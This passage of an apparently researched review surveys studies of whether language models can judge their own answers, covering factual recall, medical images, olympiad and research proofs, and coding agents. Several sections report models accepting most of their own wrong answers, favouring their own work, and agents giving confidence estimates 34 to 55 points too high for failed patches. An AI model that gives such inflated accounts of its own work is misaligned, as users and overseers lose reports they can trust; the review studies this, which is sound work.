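Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks with newer models. Checking brought larger gains on competition mathematics (AIME), school word problems (GSM8K), Sudoku and satisfiability than on graduate-level science (GPQA), two sets of college exam questions, common-sense questions and matrix multiplication. This was true whether a model judged its own answers, those of models from the same family or those of unrelated models. But self-verification brought little gain on any of the nine tasks, so the kind of task mattered mainly when a different model did the checking.

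Lu and colleagues used easy puzzles. The Sudoku grids were full size but had only 12 of 81 cells missing, and the satisfiability problems had at most eight variables, or 256 combinations to try. The results show that checking helps with easy puzzles, but not that a model can check puzzles beyond its competence. The AIME problems were hard for many of the models, but they date from 1983 onwards, and Lu and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on similar ones.

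They argue that matrix multiplication belongs with the facts because checking a product offers no shortcut, but Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known one. To check whether A times B equals C, multiply both sides by a random column of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so ten rounds miss an error at most about once in a thousand times. This saves a lot of computation on large matrices, but on the study's 4 by 4 matrices, four rounds take as many multiplications as working out the product again. The models therefore had little to gain from the algorithm even if they knew it.

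The answer format may explain some of the difference between the groups. Four of the five tasks with small gains are multiple choice, compared with none of the four with large gains. Lu and colleagues partly base the grouping on the ratio of checking accuracy to solving accuracy, which falls when a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. For example, a model that can solve 40% of the problems and guesses on the rest scores 40% on open questions but 55% with four options. It scores 70% on a balanced set of yes-or-no checks in both cases, so the ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.27 although the model checks just as well. Verifier gain doesn't have this fault and gives the same grouping, so the format is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

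### Facts the model knows, half knows or never learned

Song and colleagues expected self-checking to add nothing on factual questions, since a model either picked up the fact in training or didn't. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The Qwen-2 models' accuracy ran from 6.5% to 41.5%, and filtering their answers by their own verdicts changed it by less than one point. Across all the model families, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.8.

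The models in this test answered only "Correct" or "Incorrect" with no reasoning, a method that had also failed for some models on mathematics. The measure also leaves out the ability to recognise which questions a model can answer, and that ability could account for some of the gain from Gemma's verdicts in the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

Davidson and colleagues found a sizeable factual gap by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded statements of each. During training, they asked each model what the cure was and, separately, whether a given candidate, right or wrong, was the cure.

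Every model learned to judge whether an answer was correct before it could give the correct answer itself. For a while, a model's verdicts could be well above chance while its own answers were almost always wrong. The gap closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to judge declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

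This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can judge answers it can't produce, though it may simply be recognising that two names have appeared together. In another experiment that fits this reading, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer, and trained the models on the new version. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences didn't mark the old answer as wrong, so the old pair of names presumably still looked familiar.

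#### Three levels of exposure

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using facts that people write about to very different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They describe three regimes:

- With too little exposure to a fact, a model can neither give it nor judge it.
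- With somewhat more, it can judge the fact but often can't give it.
- With ample exposure, it can do both.

Recent events and heavily covered subjects tended to reach the last regime, and lottery numbers never fully did in any year.

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and 12% of wrong ones. That is a gap of 68 points, while a model that knew half the scores and guessed blindly at the rest would have a gap of only 50. So GPT-5.4 had some information that it couldn't turn into an answer. It may have remembered who won, which is enough to reject many wrong scores. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to its answers or its overall accuracy as a judge, as one would expect if memory is the limit.

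Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the facts in Natural Questions are well covered, so the models had already reached the last regime. This doesn't fit the scores well, because a model in that regime should answer nearly every question correctly, and the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5%. The questions could mostly be about facts the models either knew well or had never learned, but it would be odd for this to be true at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

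A difference in what the verifiers saw explains more. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, while Song and colleagues showed each model only its own attempts. A model that would recognise a cure by name but never comes up with it does well when the answer is supplied. It gains nothing from filtering its own attempts, because none of them is right. Both results can therefore hold for the same model and the same facts. The near-zero gain is the relevant result for self-verification, and the factual gap becomes useful when a search engine or another model provides the candidates. Showing the Qwen-2 models the reference answers to the questions they failed would test this explanation.

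### When checking scores below solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, disputes the idea that checking is easier than solving. On multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, it found that models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks.

Unequal chance levels can't explain why a model scores lower on checking than on four-option questions if half the candidates are correct, because guessing then scores 50% on checking and only 25% on the questions. If a model scores 70% on the questions and 65% on checking, allowing for guessing widens the gap from 5 points to 30, because the model knows the answer to 60% of the questions but can judge only 30% of the candidates.

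Comparing a model's accuracy at checking with its accuracy at solving means something different when the model checks its own answers. A verifier that accepts everything then scores the same as the solver, and one that rejects more right answers than wrong ones scores lower. Even a good verifier can reject more right answers than wrong ones when the solver is strong. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 96% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It rejects 38 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 94.7%, against the solver's 95%. Yet it has removed most of the errors, and 98.4% of the answers it accepts are right. A model can therefore be less accurate at checking than at solving and still be a useful checker. Judging whether it is useful requires its acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers.

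The models seem to have been poor at the more important task, rejecting incorrect solutions. They were more reliable at accepting correct ones, and they often missed a small error placed in an otherwise correct solution. Giving them explicit criteria for judging improved their accuracy.

### Reading a medical image

Questions about medical images are a hard test because the checker has to see the same detail as the solver. In *Verification Mirage*, six open models answered questions from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The table's acceptance rate for right answers is calculated from the study's balanced accuracy, and its solver accuracy is estimated from the study's error counts.

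| Dataset | Solver accuracy (approximate) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 64% | 88% | 68% | 60% |
| VQA-RAD | 57% | 84% | 74% | 55% |
| PathVQA | 38% | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| PMC-VQA | 27% | 87% | 73% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA | 23% | 80% | 76% | 52% |

The verifiers accepted most answers of both kinds, and on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, their verdicts were barely better than coin flips.

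The models' leniency towards their own errors made this worse. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, it accepts about 78% of its own at the lowest odds ratio in the study (2.32, for Lingshu-7B) and about 93% at the highest (8.53, for MedGemma).

Models might favour their own answers whether right or wrong. To test this, the researchers had the verifiers judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. The verifiers favoured their own right answers, but on average this preference was about 7 points stronger for their own wrong answers. The difference was large for Gemma and absent for two of the six models, and the adjusted odds ratio was not clearly different from 1 for any single model.

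#### Solving again repeats the error

Researchers can hide the proposed answer and ask the model the question again, so that it has no answer to agree with. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a closer count of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was correct only 8.3% of the time. On questions with two possible answers, it corrected only 13.9% of errors, while a coin flip would correct half. Some of the repetition may be because the researchers ran some calls with no randomness, which makes a model tend to repeat its most likely answer. Still, solving the problem again is unlikely to catch errors this stable.

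To test whether the models were using the images at all, the researchers also replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and, where possible, the same type of question. After the swap, the models still accepted about 74% of the answers they had wrongly accepted before and about 80% of those they had rightly accepted. Similar images may show the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the images, but their use of them did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Marking the relevant region on the image didn't clearly help either.

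In another test, five of the models judged proposed answers to questions such as whether the centre of a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The models got 55% of their verdicts right without help, and 60% when the prompt gave the relevant coordinate, such as the region's true horizontal position for a left-or-right question. With the coordinate, they only had to check whether a number was above or below one half. As with the Sudoku grids, making the check easy didn't mean that the models could use it. The researchers then built a repair that turns each answer into a narrower visual question.

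#### Whether this is difficulty or kind of task

The study sorts its questions into seven types, such as identifying anatomy, diagnosing disease and measuring quantities. False acceptance varied by type, but the ranges overlapped heavily and no type was uniformly safe. The types describe what a question asks for and don't rank the questions by difficulty. In a separate sample, five models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more of their wrong answers on medical images than on general ones. This could be because medical images are harder, a different kind of material, or both.

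The datasets in the table differ in difficulty. Solver accuracy is about 40 points lower on MedXpertQA than on SLAKE, and false acceptance is 8 points higher. This is weak evidence that models accept more of their own errors on harder questions, because the datasets also differ in subject and style.

The second attempts give a better idea of how hard the questions were. Models that had failed a question succeeded only 8.3% of the time on a fresh try, so most of these wrong answers come from questions close to or beyond their competence. The 71.0% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often these models accept their own wrong answers on hard image questions. The study has no matching figure for wrong answers to questions the models usually get right, so it can't show whether false acceptance rises with difficulty.

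## Check self-judgement on proofs and research mathematics

Most of the tests described so far rely on a final answer. A program can compare it with a reference, and a verifier that can solve the problem can compare it with its own answer. A proof often has no final answer. If the task is to prove that an equation has infinitely many solutions, every attempt ends with the same conclusion, so the attempts can be judged only by their arguments.

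A verifier has to judge every step of a proof because one false step can invalidate the whole, so even small error rates matter in long proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a run in which Danus, a system of cooperating models, built a proof from 499 statements, each of which its verifier had accepted separately. If one in 1,000 accepted statements were wrong, and the errors fell at random, all 499 would be right about 61% of the time. If one in 100 were wrong, the chance would be below 1%.

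Only an expert or a proof-checking program such as Lean can settle whether a proof is sound, and Lean can't read the ordinary prose in which most proofs are written. Experts are slow, and they don't always agree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two people independently mark 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. The two gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models in the study agreed with the human marks as well as the two people agreed with each other. But the solutions contained errors planted by people, so the models may do better or worse on mistakes that a model makes itself.

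### Olympiad solutions, marked step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses mistakes that models made naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, most of them answers to open-ended questions. Mathematicians with access to the official solutions spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, and judged 1,080 of them correct. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

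The graders also marked a step wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake. The 780 wrong steps therefore probably come from far fewer separate mistakes, and a verifier that misses one may then accept every step built on it.

The researchers gave the solutions to 29 verifiers, including the three models that wrote them. For each verifier, they report two kinds of average of its success rates on correct and wrong steps. The rates below follow from those averages if every verifier was better at accepting correct steps than at rejecting wrong ones, which is the general pattern in the study.

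| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

GPT-5 and Gemini missed about one wrong step in five, and the weakest verifiers accepted nearly everything. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics problems tended to be better verifiers, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum problem-solving ability before it can find errors in solutions. The verifiers often accepted poorly supported claims. In one solution, Gemini wrote that an equation held in general but showed it only at a single point, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models, marked the step correct.

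More reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model in the same family gained almost nothing, which suggests that the quick check misses the same errors each time.

#### Judging their own steps

GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. The effect was small for GPT-5. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but 85% of GPT-5's.

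Gemini also had more trouble finding errors in its own work than in other models' work, which Pandit and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so part of the explanation must be that Gemini's mistakes are hard for any of these models to see. Gemini was more likely to accept its own correct steps than those of other models, and this is better evidence that it prefers its own work, because GPT-5 showed no comparable preference for Gemini's steps.

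All three models caught Claude's errors most easily, as expected from Zhou and colleagues' finding that weak solvers make more obvious mistakes. Claude still wasn't a good judge of its own work, because it marked almost every step correct, whoever had written it.

The researchers also compared how many steps each model got right in a solution with how many of its verdicts on those steps agreed with the graders. The verdicts did better on nearly every problem, which shows that the models' rejections were right more often than wrong. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving, but a verifier can outscore the solver while missing most errors. A verifier that accepts every step scores exactly as well as the solver, and on a solution with no correct steps, a single rejection puts the verifier ahead.

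#### Comparison with an easier benchmark

In an older benchmark, ProcessBench, the verifier also has to name the first wrong step in a solution, but the problems are easier on the whole and the solvers are weaker. Scores on the new problems were much lower. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78 on ProcessBench and 37 on the new problems, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 58 and 2.5. Llama's scores on the new problems imply that it located the first mistake in about 1% of the flawed solutions.

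This is a large fall, but the solvers were also stronger, and stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. Most ProcessBench problems also have a single final answer, which a verifier can work out for itself and compare. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall came from harder problems.

### University and doctoral proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on university mathematics. Experts decided whether each of 888 proofs, written by various models, was valid, distinguishing fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The researchers had first removed proofs that were easy for a smaller model to judge, so the acceptance rates are probably worse than they would be for an unselected set.

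Claude Opus 4.8, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B each accepted 95% to 96% of the valid proofs, but also more than 60% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted only 27% of the invalid proofs, but it also rejected 21% of the valid ones, nearly always because it mistook something harmless, such as a customary omission or unusual notation, for an error.

A verifier can also reject an invalid proof for a bad reason. To measure this, Kong and colleagues had another model compare each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed with the experts' for only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were partly luck. The three most lenient models gave an explanation that agreed with the experts' for only 31% to 35% of the invalid proofs.

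#### What changes when the problems get harder

The benchmark has undergraduate problems and harder ones from doctoral qualifying exams. When the models wrote proofs themselves, they scored 17 points lower on average on the doctoral problems. The models also judged 91 proofs of 31 doctoral problems. Comparing the results for those 91 proofs with the results for all 888 gives a rough measure of how judgement changes with difficulty. In this table, a rejection counts only if the explanation was sound.

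| Verifier | Its own proofs of the doctoral problems that succeed | Valid proofs accepted, all | Valid proofs accepted, doctoral | Invalid proofs soundly rejected, all | Invalid proofs soundly rejected, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 79% | 53% | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 94% | 96% | 35% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 78% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 94% | 99% | 39% | 41% |
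| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 95% | 96% | 32% | 32% |

The models did not accept noticeably more invalid proofs as problems got harder. In all 11 configurations that the researchers tested, the last column is higher than the one before it or about the same. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did accept a smaller share of valid proofs on the harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found much the same pattern on short answers in most of the models they tested.

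The evidence is thin, however. The doctoral set contains only about 46 valid proofs, the full set includes those same proofs, and removing easily judged proofs may have evened out differences between easy and hard problems. The two sets may also have different mixes of solvers.

However, on the doctoral problems, the models that proved more of them were also better at finding errors in invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 means the two rankings match exactly). The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded in only 6% of its own attempts, so most of these problems were close to or beyond its competence. It accepted 96% of the valid proofs but found a real fault in only 32% of the invalid ones.

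When a problem has a short answer, a verifier that can't solve it often rejects correct candidates because its own answer is different. With a proof, the verifier has no answer of its own to compare, which may be why weak provers accept so many proofs here. Stronger provers had the opposite fault and tended to accept fewer valid proofs. Across the 11 configurations, proving ability was hardly related to the overall verification score.

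These results are for proofs by a mixture of models, and a model's own proofs may go wrong in different ways. When GPT-5.5 failed to prove something, the most common cause was a mistaken strategy, such as misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing (41 of 94 failures). Only 11 of the 112 invalid proofs it wrongly accepted had an error of that kind. A model that has misread a problem while proving it could easily misread it again while checking, so its results on other models' proofs may overstate its ability to check its own.

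### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test for AI made up of ten lemmas from their current research. The answers had never been public. The public models they tried themselves, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, failed on nearly all ten problems but still wrote long, well-presented proofs.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines the mathematicians' comments on these failures. One problem, set by Martin Hairer, was to determine whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events. They do not. The model started from the false claim that the distribution is equivalent to a much simpler one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the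 wrong conclusion.

A verifier that believes the same false claim will find nothing wrong with such a proof. The mistake has no citation to check and contradicts nothing else in the text. When Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the problems, all eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important unjustified claim.

AI companies then tried the problems with stronger systems. According to Liu, expert reviewers accepted about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model as correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The rejected proofs included OpenAI's for the second problem and one of Aletheia's two for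 the seventh. Aletheia's own check had presumably passed its rejected proof before experts found the flaw.

Five or six successes out of ten are good evidence of how well the systems solve problems. Measuring how well they judge their own proofs also requires knowing which proofs each company trusted before experts read them. A system that submits six proofs, all correct, and declines the other four problems judges its own work much better than one that submits ten proofs, six of them correct.

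#### Using these proofs to test a judge

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 First Proof attempts that experts had already judged, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and had GPT-5.4 evaluate them three times. When the model evaluated each proof as a whole, it accepted an average of 2.3 of the 10 invalid proofs and rejected an average of 2.7 of the 11 valid ones. It accepted Aletheia's flawed proof of the seventh problem all three times. Sun attributes the mistaken acceptances to false mathematics from areas where the model was weak, presented in a rigorous-looking form.

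Sun then required the model to write out every step in detail and justify each outside result it used. The model caught all ten invalid proofs but still failed to verify three valid ones, so it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. It also got 18 right when it read sentence by sentence without these requirements, but it accepted one invalid proof. The rejections of valid proofs mostly involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, the model did not assume that the groups under discussion can be written as groups of matrices, which experts in the field take for granted.

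These numbers are too small to rank the methods, and public discussion may have contaminated the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when simply asked to find any flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects it had learned from online material about First Proof.

Liu reports another test, which deliberately used weak judges to imitate problems beyond a model's reliable ability. It measured the share of invalid proofs a judge could catch while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. With a single verdict on each proof, gpt-oss-120b caught 54% of the invalid olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues. It caught none of the invalid First Proof solutions, and none in a set of solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates.

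A score of zero means that the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. That limit is very tight for small sets. The First Proof set had 35 valid proofs, so two wrongful rejections were enough to bring the score down to zero. The result still matters to anyone who needs to keep nearly all correct proofs, which are scarce on hard problems, but it makes the judge look worse at telling valid proofs from invalid ones than it was.

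### When models screen large numbers of problems

Liu also notes that Aletheia worked on 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four of them autonomously. When so few candidates are correct, it matters a great deal how often the verifier accepts wrong proofs. If a system produced one candidate per problem, a verifier that accepted the four correct ones and 5% of the rest would send experts about 39 proofs, about 35 of them wrong.

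A strict enough verifier can keep that number down. In *QED*, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, and experts confirmed all 17 that the verifier accepted. An early version of the system also used one model for both jobs, in separate calls, and often missed subtle flaws. The later version first checks for problems such as an altered question, missing parts or invented citations, and only then examines the argument step by step.

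*QED* reports a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but this figure measures precision. With only 17 accepted proofs, all of them correct, up to about 16% of the proofs that the verifier accepts could still be wrong. If most of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the false acceptance rate was very low. The verifier also rejected every candidate for the projects that the system never solved, which makes this one of the most favourable results for self-verification on problems beyond a model's competence. It is uncertain how far the result extends to other problems, because the 18 projects came from seven experts and the candidates for a single project are likely to resemble one another.

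Smaller errors can still get through a strict check. Rethlas, another system that alternates between writing and checking, used GPT-5.5 to prove a result about algebraic groups. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, but Rethlas must quote in full any theorem it cites. The model instead cited a freely available survey, whose version of the theorem omits the part the proof needed. The verifier was instructed to check citations but accepted this one.

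#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is the largest case so far. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given its internal model about 4,000 problems. According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts were still unverified when OpenAI published them. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reported that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

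Less than a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen within days. These seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, which is a lower bound on the share with errors because few people could have read much of the material in that time.

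Liu reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints on major problems, including one about the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. Liu helped develop OSVerify, and the eleven are not a random sample of the 722. But these were prominent results, which a company has good reason to check carefully. The gap between 2.4% and eleven out of eleven suggests that the number of known errors depends mostly on how hard people have looked.

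The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived revision, so checking a manuscript for errors and checking whether its theorem is true can give different answers. Someone who wants to publish a proof needs the manuscript to be sound, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true may care less about errors that an expert can repair. They have no way of telling in advance, though, which errors can be repaired.

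### What computer-checked proofs leave open

AI has since proved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from a then unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also formalised each argument in Lean. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof is a Lean file of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

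These results show that models can solve extremely hard problems, but they provide very little evidence about whether models can judge their own work in ordinary language, because Lean checked the proofs. When Lean rejects a step, the model can try something else, however confident it was. A model with poor judgement could in principle find a long proof this way if it kept producing new attempts and used the error messages well. The Riemann hypothesis proof doesn't show how often Claude would accept a flawed ten-page argument in English.

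Deciding whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, a problem El Louadi raised, still requires judgement in ordinary language. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. Liu reports a dispute over whether the proof's formal statement accurately expresses the informal one.

The models in the two benchmark studies are also older than those behind the most recent results. For current models, the evidence on checking in ordinary language comes mostly from individual cases. One is an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve separate checks of an early draft, by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error. OSVerify, a tool described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited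 Expert Review* (2026), then found an error using the older GPT-5.6 Sol and suggested corrections in the three places it affected. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real.

In a second case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error that Codex had missed. GPT-6 Pro corrected the error, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex raised no objection. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof again.

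Liu chose both cases to show what the tool can do, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. They do show that several reports of no errors from leading models are weak evidence that a research proof is right. In the Manin case, an older model found the error once the search was better organised, so the strongest models could recognise at least some of the errors they miss.

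## Check self-judgement on long tasks done by agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its answer may be a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) or a complete data analysis. A judge can gather evidence beyond the answer itself by opening the files the patch changes, searching the rest of the program and sometimes running it. But a patch has to do what the request asked without breaking anything else, and a judge finds only the faults it thinks to look for.

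Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well agents estimate their success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average change covers 107 lines in about four files, and tests are used to check whether a patch works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate agents running the same model estimated the chance of success. One saw only the request and the existing code, others saw the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and two reviewed the finished patch, one of them with instructions to look for bugs. These judges could read and search files but not run the code.

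| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Ranking score before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking score after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
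| Ranking score after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

### Calibration and discrimination

The averages in the table measure calibration, which is how well the estimates match the results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. The ranking scores, calculated like the earlier score for Gemma's classifier, measure discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

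An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell successes from failures, and vice versa. If it gave all of GPT's patches a 35% chance of success, it would be well calibrated on average, but its estimates wouldn't help a user decide which patches to read. If it gave every success 95% and every failure 90%, it would be badly calibrated, but a user could still sort the patches perfectly.

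After doing the work, all three models gave estimates that were 34 to 55 points too high, and their ranking scores were close to chance. A team that accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failed ones.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair, because a user with records of past results can fit a curve that converts the stated estimates into realistic ones. When Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT, the typical gap between estimates and results fell from 42 points to 1. But the corrected estimates probably all sat near 35%, since the originals barely separated good patches from bad. A user could learn from them how often GPT fails, but little about which patches to distrust. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, and concluded that their stated confidence can be used to rank attempts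 but needs correcting before anyone reads it as a probability.

### Before, during and after the work

For all three models, judgements made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. The evidence is weak because the 95% intervals overlap heavily. The interval for GPT's ranking score is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. If there were no real difference, all three models would still show this pattern about one time in eight.

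Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting for the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the main risk was getting the exact name of a setting right without outside documentation. The reviewer of the finished patch thought its logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

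An estimate made before the work starts can reflect only how hard the task looks, so it is the same for every attempt. It can help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which of two patches for the same task to keep. Reviewing the patch should provide information about the particular attempt, but here it made no measurable difference.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful for spotting failure. Confidence fell between the first and last checks on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much on successes as on failures. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, with a slightly larger drop on successes. Stopping runs when confidence fell would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones. When a fresh agent saw the finished patches, the average went back up to 61%.

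### Asking for bugs

Under the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer had to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success. One task was a fix to the online book catalogue Open Library, and the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later step would leave the new field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

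The bug-finding prompt lowered every model's average estimate by 12 to 15 points. When most patches fail, lower estimates are better calibrated even if the reviewer has found nothing. To separate general pessimism from real bug detection, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell on working and failing patches. GPT's fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, so the prompt only made it more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Their ranking scores also rose, so the search for bugs may have added real information, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

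The researchers also tested whether models favour their own patches, using 25 patches per comparison. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT did solve more of the tasks, so the gap seems to reflect a shared opinion of whose patches were better more than favouritism. Both judges were far too optimistic about both models' patches.

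### Newer models reviewing finished code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten newer models as reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and let them write and run their own tests. For each model, they paired 109 of its wrong implementations with its own correct implementations of the same requests. Every reviewer accepted or rejected each of the 2,180 implementations without knowing who had written it.

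The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, Kimi K3 and two GLM models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. For every model, the acceptance rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for correct implementations than for wrong ones.

This is a hard test. The models that wrote the wrong implementations had submitted them as finished, so few easily noticed errors remained. Some of the implementations counted as wrong because they broke an earlier feature, which a reviewer concentrating on the current request could easily miss. Reviewers struggled even though these problems weren't beyond the models' competence, since every one of the models that wrote the implementations had solved each request in another attempt.

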